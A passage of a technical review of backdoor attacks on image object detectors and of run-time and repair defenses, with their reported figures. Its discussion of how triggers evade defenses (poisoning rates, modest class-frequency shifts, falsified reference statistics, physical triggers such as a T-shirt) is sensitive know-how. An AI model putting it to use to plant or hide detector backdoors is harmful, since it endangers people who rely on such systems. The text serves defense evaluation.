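*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adapted STRIP by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in a picture. At a false positive rate of 5%, this version missed at least 30% of the triggered pictures in each of four kinds of attack. Averaging may be part of the problem. If nine ordinary boxes have an entropy of 0.5 and the box affected by the trigger has an entropy of 0, the average is 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from that of a clean picture.

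Detector Cleanse tests each bounding box separately. It blends 100 patches from clean objects into a region of the box, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the 100 predictions. The patches can come from a different dataset than the training images.

For an ordinary object, the patches pull the prediction toward various classes, so the entropy is moderate. If a trigger has created or relabeled the object, the model still predicts the target label with high confidence, and the entropy is unusually low. A trigger that hides an object counteracts the features of its true class, which spreads the probabilities more evenly and raises the entropy. Detector Cleanse flags an image if the entropy of any box falls outside a normal range, which was 0.21 to 0.81 in one setting.

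Chan and colleagues tested this setting on one type of detector, Faster R-CNN, with 500 clean pictures and 500 that carried a digital chessboard pattern. Accuracy was 91.0% for triggers that create an object, 88.6% for those that relabel one, 87.3% for those that hide one, and 82.6% for those that relabel everything in the picture.

The published error rates are hard to reconcile with these figures. For triggers that create objects, the paper reports 4.1% missed triggers and 4.9% false alarms. If each rate were measured on its own 500 pictures, the accuracy would be 95.5%, but the reported accuracy is 91.0%, which is 100% minus both rates. Either the accuracy is too low or the error rates should be doubled. In the second case, Detector Cleanse missed about 15% of the triggers that hide objects and flagged about 10% of clean pictures.

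Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on their own backdoor, which responds to a person holding an umbrella overhead. Of 30 triggered samples, the defense flagged five when the backdoor relabeled the person and one when it hid the person. Narrowing the normal range and adding more patches did not help. They suggest that a blended patch disrupts the relation between the person and the umbrella, so the backdoor stops working and the box behaves like any other. Any trigger that fades or breaks under blending could escape detection in the same way.

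### Changing the background and moving a stop sign

TRACE, introduced at CVPR 2025 in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, alters the input image in two ways, one for triggers that make detections appear and one for triggers that make them disappear. It needs only the detector's output boxes, classes and confidences.

Object detectors rely partly on an object's surroundings. Cars are usually on roads, so a detector's confidence in a car changes when the car is placed in the sky. In the TRACE experiments, the confidence for ordinary objects fluctuated across ten backgrounds, while a digital trigger that the detector reported as a "person" kept nearly the same confidence on all ten.

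Cutting out every object would take too much computation, so TRACE blends various background photographs faintly into the whole picture, for example at 15% opacity. It then calculates the variance of the detector's confidence in each object. If a car gets 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 on four backgrounds, the variance is 0.025. A trigger that gets 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95 has a variance of only 0.00005. TRACE uses the lowest variance in the picture, so it can still detect a single trigger among many ordinary objects.

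Some ordinary objects also keep a stable confidence. Stop signs all have the same shape and color, so detectors recognize them easily on any background, and a test based on variance alone would flag every picture with a stop sign in it. To prevent this, TRACE compares each object with a reference picture of its predicted class using SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. TRACE ignores objects with an SSIM above 0.1. This excludes stop signs but not a chessboard reported as a "person", which doesn't look like the reference person.

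The filter should also keep a basketball that the detector reports as a person. It might wrongly discard a stickered stop sign that the detector reports as a speed-limit sign, because two traffic signs may look alike enough to pass the low threshold.

When a trigger hides an object, the detector draws no box around it, so there is no confidence to measure. TRACE handles this case by pasting a stop sign into the picture as a probe. In a clean picture, the detector recognizes the sign almost anywhere. If the picture contains such a trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near the trigger and recovers once the sign covers it. The detector may then also find objects that the trigger had hidden. A pasted car worked badly as a probe because the detector's confidence in it changed with its position.

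Instead of sliding one sign over the whole picture, TRACE pastes several at random positions and repeats this about 50 times. It measures how much the signs' confidences and the other detections vary, and combines the two tests:

score = σ(variance over sign positions) − σ(variance over backgrounds)

The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) puts both variances on a common scale. A high score means the picture probably contains a trigger. A defender with no data for choosing a threshold can use 0.

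The sign has to cover the trigger to restore normal detection, and it may not be able to cover a printed T-shirt close to the camera. With the recommended settings of 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of signs, the detector also has to process about 80 altered copies of each picture, or about 2,400 copies per second for video at 30 frames per second. The TRACE paper lists the extra time as a limitation.

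### Scores on 42 backdoored detectors

The developers tested TRACE on 42 backdoored models, covering seven attacks on each of six combinations of detector and image collection. The combinations used three types of detector and three collections. They report an average F1 score of 0.880 and an average AUROC of 0.897. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged pictures that contain a trigger, and 1 is perfect. Averaging the paper's detailed results gives slightly lower figures, which the table compares with those of four other run-time methods.

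| Method | Average F1 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| TeCo | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| STRIP | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Detector Cleanse's F1 of 0.66 is poor, because flagging every picture would give 0.67 if half the test pictures contained triggers. TeCo, STRIP and SCALE-UP were close to chance, although TeCo and SCALE-UP had average AUROCs above 0.9 in their original tests on classifiers. According to the TRACE paper, these three methods alter all pixels in the same way, even though the objects fill only a small part of most pictures.

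They also object that Detector Cleanse requires knowing the attack in advance, because some triggers lower the entropy and others raise it. That criticism seems too strong, since Chan and colleagues flag entropy that is either above or below a set range. But Detector Cleanse did badly in the new tests even on Faster R-CNN, the detector used in its original evaluation. Its AUROC in the new tests on that detector was 0.59 for attacks that create objects and 0.61 for attacks that hide them, though the images came from COCO instead of PASCAL VOC.

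TRACE's average AUROC varied by detector, at about 0.90 on the YOLO models, 0.85 on Faster R-CNN and 0.82 on DETR. An attacker who trains a model specifically to evade TRACE can partly evade it, but this lowers the attack's success rate.

### Two ordinary objects as the trigger

In one of the seven attacks, the trigger is the presence of two ordinary objects in the same picture, such as a person and an umbrella. The attacker changes only the labels, so the objects were presumably already in the photographs and vary as real objects do. This makes the trigger the closest of the seven to an everyday physical one.

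TRACE's AUROC for this attack was between 0.75 and 0.85. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, it was the lowest of the seven for every detector.

A likely reason is that TRACE relies on the trigger being a uniform pattern that the model recognizes regardless of context. Detectors recognize umbrellas, like other objects, partly from their surroundings. A backdoor triggered by a pair of objects also should not affect the detection of a nearby stop sign, although a person hidden by the backdoor may be detected again when the sign covers the umbrella.

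SCALE-UP's AUROC on the same attack was 0.28 to 0.37, far enough below 0.5 that it usually rated triggered pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. SCALE-UP relies on the trigger surviving when pixel values are multiplied, but washing out an umbrella this way may deactivate the backdoor and change the detections. TeCo did better on this attack than on most others, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69.

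None of the main experiments on TRACE uses a trigger object placed in front of a camera for the test, so the two-object attack is the best available evidence on real objects. It covers only one way of using them.

### Repairing the picture instead of flagging it

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to recover the correct detections from a triggered picture, much as Februus does for classifiers.

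ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths. A pretrained image restoration network repairs each copy, and the detector processes all 45. ODPure groups boxes that have the same class and nearly the same position, and keeps only groups of roughly ten or more. It returns the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group.

Like TeCo, the method relies on triggers resisting damage less evenly than ordinary objects do, so false detections should appear in too few copies to form a group. However, a group needs only about ten of the 45 copies, so a trigger that survives in a quarter of them could still get a false object past the defense. The low threshold does make hidden objects easier to recover.

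Zeng and colleagues tested a chessboard pattern and a picture of a Poké Ball, the red and white ball from the Pokémon games, as triggers. They call the ball a physical-world trigger, but COCO and PASCAL VOC consist of existing photographs, so they must have added it to the image files. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair, averaged over two types of detector and both image collections.

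| Attack | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | Poké Ball, before | Poké Ball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels objects | 92% | 9% | 94% | 33% |
| Hides objects | 87% | 23% | 83% | 25% |
| Creates false objects | 90% | 0% | 98% | 16% |

Both triggers are digital, but the comparison shows what happens when a trigger looks like an object. Zeng and colleagues had suspected that the restoration network might rebuild the ball as a harmless item. The results for relabeled and created objects fit that suspicion, but the ball made almost no difference when the trigger hid objects. In the worst case, with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the ball still relabeled objects 46% of the time after the repair.

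Zeng and colleagues report that a plain white patch was harder to remove than the ball. Stickers and tape are often just as plain. Detection accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models, but it would be hard to restore 45 copies of every frame quickly enough for a moving car.

### Disagreement between the two stages of a detector

A check on the whole model avoids this overhead because the defender runs it only once. In an early attempt, Chan and colleagues adapted the one-pixel signature, which classifies models as clean or backdoored without looking for a trigger. It correctly classified 17 of 30 models, barely better than the 15 or so expected from guessing, since half the models were clean.

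*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) looks for backdoors by comparing the two stages of detectors such as Faster R-CNN. The first stage, the region proposal network, marks regions that probably contain an object, and the second classifies each region. If a backdoor affects mainly one stage, the two should disagree. For example, the first stage might give a region containing a pedestrian hidden by the backdoor a score of 0.95, while the second gives it 0.10.

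The check calculates this difference for every region, drops negligible differences and averages the rest. It reports a backdoor if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 0.58 in the experiments. Zhang trained clean and backdoored versions of four two-stage detectors, using five random starting points for each. The clean versions averaged 0.46 to 0.55 and the backdoored ones 0.61 to 0.72. The threshold separates the two ranges, but they are only 0.06 apart.

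The published procedure also requires pictures that contain the trigger. A company that has just bought a detector has no such pictures, and if it did, it would already have good reason to suspect a backdoor. In that case the check is more useful for finding which stage to repair, and Zhang also used it for this. In all the experiments, the trigger was a digital white patch in the middle of an object, and the backdoor hid that object.

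In the August 2026 study that retested ODSCAN, Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested this check on Faster R-CNN against three scene-level attacks. The check cannot run on single-stage detectors such as YOLOv5.

| Attack | AUROC, PASCAL VOC | AUROC, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| GMA (relabels every object) | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Blinding (hides every object) | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Sponge (fills the scene with false objects) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

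Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that scene-level attacks corrupt both stages at once, so the disagreement disappears. That would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.00. A score of 0.00 means that every backdoored model had a lower average disagreement than every clean one, the opposite of what the check assumes. A version that also flagged unusually low disagreement might have caught the Sponge models.

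### Counting the classes a detector predicts

DistScan, the scanner Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in the same study, compares how often a detector predicts each class on clean images with how often that class appeared in the training data.

A detector learns how often each class appears in its training data, as well as what the objects look like. If an attacker adds many pictures in which every object is labeled "bus", the model trains on more "bus" labels than the clean data contain. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting bias remains even without a trigger and shows up in the candidate boxes the detector produces before non-maximum suppression.

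DistScan runs the detector on clean pictures, discards candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. It converts the counts into shares *q* and compares them with the training shares *p*, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, using natural logarithms.

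Suppose the training data contain 50% cars, 30% people and 20% buses, and the detector's candidates are 30% cars, 30% people and 40% buses. The averages *m* are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Class | Training share *p* | Predicted share *q* | Average *m* | *p* ln(*p*/*m*) | *q* ln(*q*/*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1116 | −0.0863 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1151 |
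| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0305 | 0.0288 |

The average of 0.0305 and 0.0288 gives a divergence of about 0.030 nats. A clean detector might predict 48%, 31% and 21%, which gives a divergence of only 0.0002 nats. DistScan reports a backdoor if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

DistScan's accuracy depends on the clean pictures it uses. YOLOv5 learns to classify from whole pictures, so DistScan gives it whole pictures. The second stage of Faster R-CNN learns from regions around objects, so DistScan gives it cropped pictures of single objects, ten for each class. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN whole pictures instead, DistScan's average accuracy on PASCAL VOC dropped from 96% to 68%. The confidence cutoff can matter as much. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%, though it made no difference on PASCAL VOC.

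### How accurate is DistScan?

On the 288 models of the ODSCAN retest, DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. The detection rates correspond to 204 of the 216 backdoored models.

That accuracy is probably too optimistic, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues set each threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. They also seem to have chosen a new threshold for each attack. On COCO with YOLOv5, one of the 18 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored in the comparison with Blinding, but none was in the comparisons with the other two attacks, which should have used the same clean models. A buyer with a single detector does not know which attack to expect, so they can't choose a threshold to suit it.

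Choosing the threshold after scoring the models can inflate a scanner's accuracy. With 18 backdoored and 18 clean models, random scores would appear about 59% accurate on average, instead of 50%. DistScan's results are far above that, and its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to set the threshold using only clean models, as a buyer would have to do.

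DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87 on 18 further combinations of attack and detector (360 more models), compared with 0.73 for the module disagreement check. Six of these combinations appear to involve scene-level attacks. If DistScan matched its main-test AUROC of about 0.97 on those six, it averaged about 0.82 on the attacks that affect individual objects, the kind a physical attacker would probably use to hide one person.

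### Does the trigger's appearance matter to DistScan?

DistScan doesn't need an image containing the trigger, so folds, shadows and changes of angle cannot disrupt the test. It also doesn't assume that the trigger is small, flat or attached to its victim. Its result depends on how training changed the frequency of each predicted class. In the experiments, this change depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks with a target class raised the predicted frequency of that class, attacks that hide one class lowered the frequency of the hidden class, and Sponge and Blinding changed the frequencies of many classes at once.

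An attacker with a modest goal may therefore be harder to catch. If poisoning shifted only 1% of predictions from cars to buses, the shares in the example would be 49%, 30% and 21%. The divergence would be about 0.0001, less than that of the clean detector. Poisoning a small part of the training data can be enough for a physical backdoor. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of the training pictures in their umbrella attack, and its success rate leveled off once more than 0.9% were poisoned.

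The trigger's appearance could still indirectly make the backdoor easier for DistScan to find. A model may need more poisoned pictures to learn an object that looks different each time, and this would probably increase the shift. A trigger that resembles ordinary objects might also set off the backdoor slightly in clean pictures. In the videos of Zhao and colleagues, the backdoor acted on an average of 0.5% to 3.9% of frames in which the umbrella was not in the required position.

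DistScan also relies on accurate reference class frequencies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues assume the defender has them, because some publishers document their training data and the TrojAI organizers supplied such statistics. But a buyer may get the frequencies from the same company that supplied the model. If that company planted the backdoor, it could publish figures that match the detector's biased predictions. A buyer could avoid this risk only if the model was trained on a public dataset whose class frequencies anyone can count.

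Nobody seems to have tested DistScan with real objects as triggers. In their main experiments, Wang, Zhao and colleagues varied the triggers' pattern, size and placement, but they describe no trigger recorded by a camera. Chan and colleagues and Zhang also tested their defenses only on digital patterns. Abbasi and colleagues call for testing detector defenses with physical triggers, partly covered objects and varied lighting. *BadDet+* (2026) proposes stronger attacks on object detectors as a benchmark, but it does not test run-time detection and leaves a full comparison of defenses to future work.

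## What happens when detector defenses face photographs of real triggers?

At least three studies tested defenses on object detectors when the trigger was a real object in front of a camera. Two run-time tests missed almost every triggered picture, and retraining on clean images weakened a backdoor without removing it. A fourth study repaired detectors with a newer method that worked well on digitally inserted triggers, but its results on photographed ones are harder to interpret. Many published attacks on detectors barely work when the trigger is a real object, so a defense's detection rate on them is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attack that succeeds in front of a camera.

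### A T-shirt that an accuracy test does not reveal

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, trained detectors to miss anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online. They filmed volunteers in 17 videos, indoors and outdoors, at distances of up to 10 meters. In 16 of the videos, three types of detector missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of frames on average, and Faster R-CNN did so in 94%. In the remaining video, everyone walked away from the camera, which hid the bear, and the detectors found them all.

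The table shows results from the usual acceptance test, run on a public set of labeled photographs. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | All 20 classes, clean model | All 20 classes, backdoored model | "Person", clean model | "Person", backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
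| YOLOv3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| CenterNet | 76.5 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.8 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

The scores barely differ, even for "person", the only class the backdoor affects. Trying similar clothes would not have helped either. When five students each wore the same shirt in a different color, the detector missed only the one in blue. The training photographs included correctly labeled people in the black and yellow versions. This probably made the backdoor more selective, as extra bandanas did in the face study by Wenger and colleagues.

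### Two run-time tests and a round of retraining

Ma and colleagues tested no defenses because they knew of none designed for object detectors. They did retrain a backdoored CenterNet on clean images to add two classes, elephants and stop signs, and then measured how often the T-shirt still triggered the backdoor.

The test of Detector Cleanse on the umbrella backdoor, described earlier, also used real objects. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the samples came from their own videos or from COCO, but both sources show real people under real umbrellas, because the attack changes only the labels. *FIGhost* tests STRIP against a trigger on a traffic sign, a heart in fluorescent ink that turns red under ultraviolet light.

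| Trigger | Test material | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under an umbrella | 30 triggered samples | Detector Cleanse | 5 flagged when the backdoor relabels the person, 1 when it hides the person |
| Fluorescent heart on a sign | 104 photographs | STRIP | Attack success fell from 100% to 98% on Faster R-CNN and from 96% to 92% on YOLOv11 |
| T-shirt | 16 videos | Retraining on clean images | Attack success fell from 99% to 79% |

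A weak attack cannot explain the umbrella result, because the backdoor worked in more than 95% of frames on average in the team's videos. But the test flagged five of only 30 samples, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Zhao and colleagues also give no false positive rate. Detector Cleanse flagged roughly 5% to 10% of clean pictures in its original evaluation, so catching one sample in 30 is no better than flagging at random.

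*FIGhost* reports attack success rates instead of detection rates, but its percentages convert to whole numbers of photographs. By those counts, STRIP apparently stopped 2 of 104 successful attacks on Faster R-CNN and 4 of 100 on YOLOv11. If the team allowed a false positive rate of 1% to 5%, as earlier tests of STRIP did, flagging photographs at random at that rate would have stopped about as many attacks. JPEG compression, a simpler defense, did not help on either detector.

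*FIGhost* suggests that STRIP fails because the heart is on the sign and not in a corner of the picture, so blending in another image disturbs the trigger and the sign together. Fading alone is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the tattoos in the face study, because the training images showed the heart at many levels of brightness. The test photographs were also unusually uniform, with the camera and the lamp always 5 meters from the sign and the same ambient light. STRIP therefore seems to fail on a real trigger even when the trigger's appearance changes little.

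The backdoor in the retrained CenterNet worked better at close range. In the four videos filmed within 2 meters, the T-shirt still hid its wearer in every frame. In the other twelve, where the maximum distance was 5 to 10 meters, it hid its wearer 71% of the time on average. Ma and colleagues expect longer retraining to weaken the backdoor further, but their results suggest it might disappear at a distance first and remain for people close to the camera.

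Zhao and colleagues also state that their backdoor evades Django, arguing that Django looks for a small, fixed trigger while theirs is a spatial relation between two objects. This is plausible, but they give no results for it. They inspected heat maps of the image regions that influenced YOLOv8. When the backdoor relabeled the person, the influence spread naturally over the person and the umbrella, and when it hid the person, no region stood out. A defense that cuts out the most influential region would have little to target, though inspecting examples doesn't give a detection rate.

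Other work on physical triggers does not include such a test. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles but pasted the pictures into their test images, and they evaluated no defenses. The papers on TRACE, DistScan and ODSCAN report no tests with a trigger placed in front of a camera.

### Repairing a detector without finding the trigger

A buyer could also retrain a detector without first deciding whether it contains a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning is usually too weak to remove one. In *BadDet+*, after fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, the attack that hides signs still had a success rate above 40% in most cases. The same researchers then developed a stronger method for detectors, adversarial fine-tuning.

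Dunnett and colleagues' method needs the suspect detector and a small set of clean, labeled images. For each image, it picks an object that the detector already recognizes and searches for a faint change to the pixels inside the object's box that makes the detector mislabel or miss the object. It then adjusts the detector to give the right answer despite the change.

The defender doesn't know which error the attacker wanted, so the search pursues both. Let *s*_wrong be the highest score for any incorrect class, *s*_max the highest score for any class, and τ the confidence needed to report an object. The search tries to reduce two losses:

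mislabeling loss = ln(1 + e^(τ − *s*_wrong))

missing loss = ln(1 + e^(*s*_max − τ))

The mislabeling loss falls as an incorrect class's score approaches the threshold τ, and the missed-detection loss falls as every score drops below it. The method gives more weight to the smaller loss because the detector is closer to making that error. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a stop sign scores 0.6 as "stop" and 0.2 as "speed limit". The losses are 0.85 for mislabeling and 0.74 for missing, so the weights are 47% and 53%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights cannot be more uneven than about 73% to 27%, so every search optimizes for both errors to some extent. A further penalty favors changes that raise the score of one incorrect class instead of several.

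Once it has found a change, the method adds a repair loss to the detector's usual training loss:

repair loss = ln(1 + e^(τ − *s*_true)) + ln(1 + e^(*s*_wrong − τ))

Here *s*_true is the score for the correct class. Reducing the first part of the loss raises this score toward and past the threshold, and reducing the second pushes the scores for the incorrect classes below it. Dunnett and colleagues apply this loss only to the boxes matched to the chosen object. The usual loss also covers many other boxes, which would dilute the correction, much as they mislead an ordinary trigger search.

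A scanner such as ODSCAN has to find one pattern that works on many images, whereas the repair can use a different change for every object. None of these changes has to look like a T-shirt or a sticker. The repair assumes that the search will tend to find the same weakness in the detector that the trigger exploits, so that correcting the errors these changes cause also weakens the backdoor.

Limiting the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels worked best. Smaller changes did little, and results worsened at 32 levels, which Dunnett and colleagues attribute to the search finding errors unrelated to the backdoor. Their mathematical analysis supports the individual steps but does not prove that the search finds the right weakness, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

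### Attack success before and after the repair

Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on three detectors, FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO (a member of the DETR family), with backdoors that relabel or hide objects. The trigger was a blue square pasted into the images. They used about 5% of the clean training data for the repair, or 500 images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset.

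The table gives median results after the repair. Correct detection is the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their true class, measured for the relabeling attacks. Fine-pruning removes little-used neurons. The sharpness-aware variant favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

| Repair method | Attack success, PASCAL VOC | Correct detection, PASCAL VOC | Attack success, traffic signs | Correct detection, traffic signs |
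|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 10% | 72% | 36% |
| Fine-pruning | 97% | 3% | 87% | 13% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 95% | 16% | 65% | 43% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16% | 68% | 4% | 86% |

The repair reduced the detector's mAP on clean images by about 10%. With a quarter as many clean images, attack success rose to 27% on PASCAL VOC and 11% on traffic signs, still far below the rates for the other methods. Judging by the published time per batch, repairing the detector with 100 images would take roughly 15 to 30 minutes on one high-end processor, and it adds no delay once the detector is in use.

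The medians combine attacks that relabel objects with attacks that hide them, and the repair was much less effective against hiding. On PASCAL VOC, relabeling attacks still succeeded 13% of the time after the repair, and hiding attacks 38%. None of the eight versions the team tried brought the hiding rate below 36%. That rate includes objects that a clean detector would also miss, so it somewhat overstates the backdoor's remaining effect. On traffic signs, hiding attacks succeeded 25% of the time after a repair that used the repair loss, and 14% when that loss was left out. The method does not address backdoors that create false objects.

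Dunnett and colleagues also tested whether the repair carries over to real triggers, using the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), a set of photographs of signs with a real trigger on them. The dataset first appeared in a 2024 study led by Bao Gia Doan, *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks against Object Detectors in the Physical World*.

The repair study's tables list only results after repair. The best available figures for attack success before repair come from *BadDet+*, which tested the same three types of detector on the same two sets of signs, also with triggers placed at random during training. The models may not be the same.

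| Attack | Edited images, before repair | Edited images, after repair | Photographed signs, before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels the sign | 83% to 93% | 1% | 67% to 81% |
| Hides the sign | 84% to 92% | 25% | 62% to 77% |

Dunnett and colleagues plot the results for photographed signs after repair but don't list the rates. They write that attack success on these photographs was typically "the same or stronger" than on edited images, and conclude that real triggers are at least as effective as inserted ones. If so, the rates of 1% and 25% are probably a lower limit for real signs. It would also mean that the repair reduced the response to inserted triggers more than to real ones, because the real ones had been less effective before it. Correct detection was similar on average but varied more, which they attribute to lighting, viewing angle and print quality.

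These are still the most encouraging results for any detector defense on real triggers, because the repair seems to carry over, at least roughly, from edited images to photographs. But they cover only flat blue squares on traffic signs. The team did not test the method on a trigger that folds, such as a T-shirt, or on a spatial relation, such as a person under an umbrella.

### Many published attacks barely work on real signs

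According to *BadDet+*, Doan's study found that backdoors trained on inserted triggers often respond poorly to real ones. *BadDet+* compared several attacks on edited images and on PTSD. The table gives success rates for three attacks that hide signs, with the trigger in the same position on the sign in training and testing. UBA is a 2023 attack, and Doan's team designed Morph to work better on real signs.

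| Detector | UBA, edited | UBA, photographed | Morph, edited | Morph, photographed | BadDet+, edited | BadDet+, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 13% | 8% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 28% | 27% | 64% | 55% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 38% | 54% | 51% | 93% | 66% |

UBA is much less effective on real signs with FCOS and YOLOv5, and it hardly works with Faster R-CNN even on edited images. The original papers reported better results partly because some measured the drop in overall detection accuracy. That score also falls when a detector draws duplicate or misplaced boxes, so a low score does not show that an object disappeared. Poisoning more of the training data did not fix UBA without badly reducing accuracy on clean images.

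The comparison favors the team's own attack, which requires control of the training process, and the team had to adapt Morph to hide signs of every class. The comparison also doesn't show that physical attacks on detectors are generally weak. The T-shirt and umbrella backdoors, whose training data included photographs of the real objects, worked on almost every frame of real video. On Faster R-CNN, however, the T-shirt hid its wearer in only 14% of frames on average until Ma and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as poisoning the data.

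A weak attack makes a defense's detection rate hard to interpret. UBA hid about one in 200 photographed signs from Faster R-CNN. A run-time test that flagged none of 200 such photographs would miss about one successful attack, while a test that flagged all 200 would raise about 199 alarms over signs the backdoor had not hidden.

Success rates for attacks that relabel objects can also be misleading, because the detector may still report the correct class. The original BadDet attack made Faster R-CNN report the attacker's class on 98% of photographed signs, but the detector also reported the correct class on more than 99% of them, so at least 97% had both labels. A crude check for objects with two conflicting labels would catch nearly all of these attacks. Against the stronger attack in *BadDet+*, the same check would catch at most 29%, because the detector reported the correct class on only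 29% of the signs.

The tests of TRACE predate *BadDet+*, so they could not include that paper's stronger attacks. DistScan was tested only on models whose triggers clearly worked, but this was checked on edited images.
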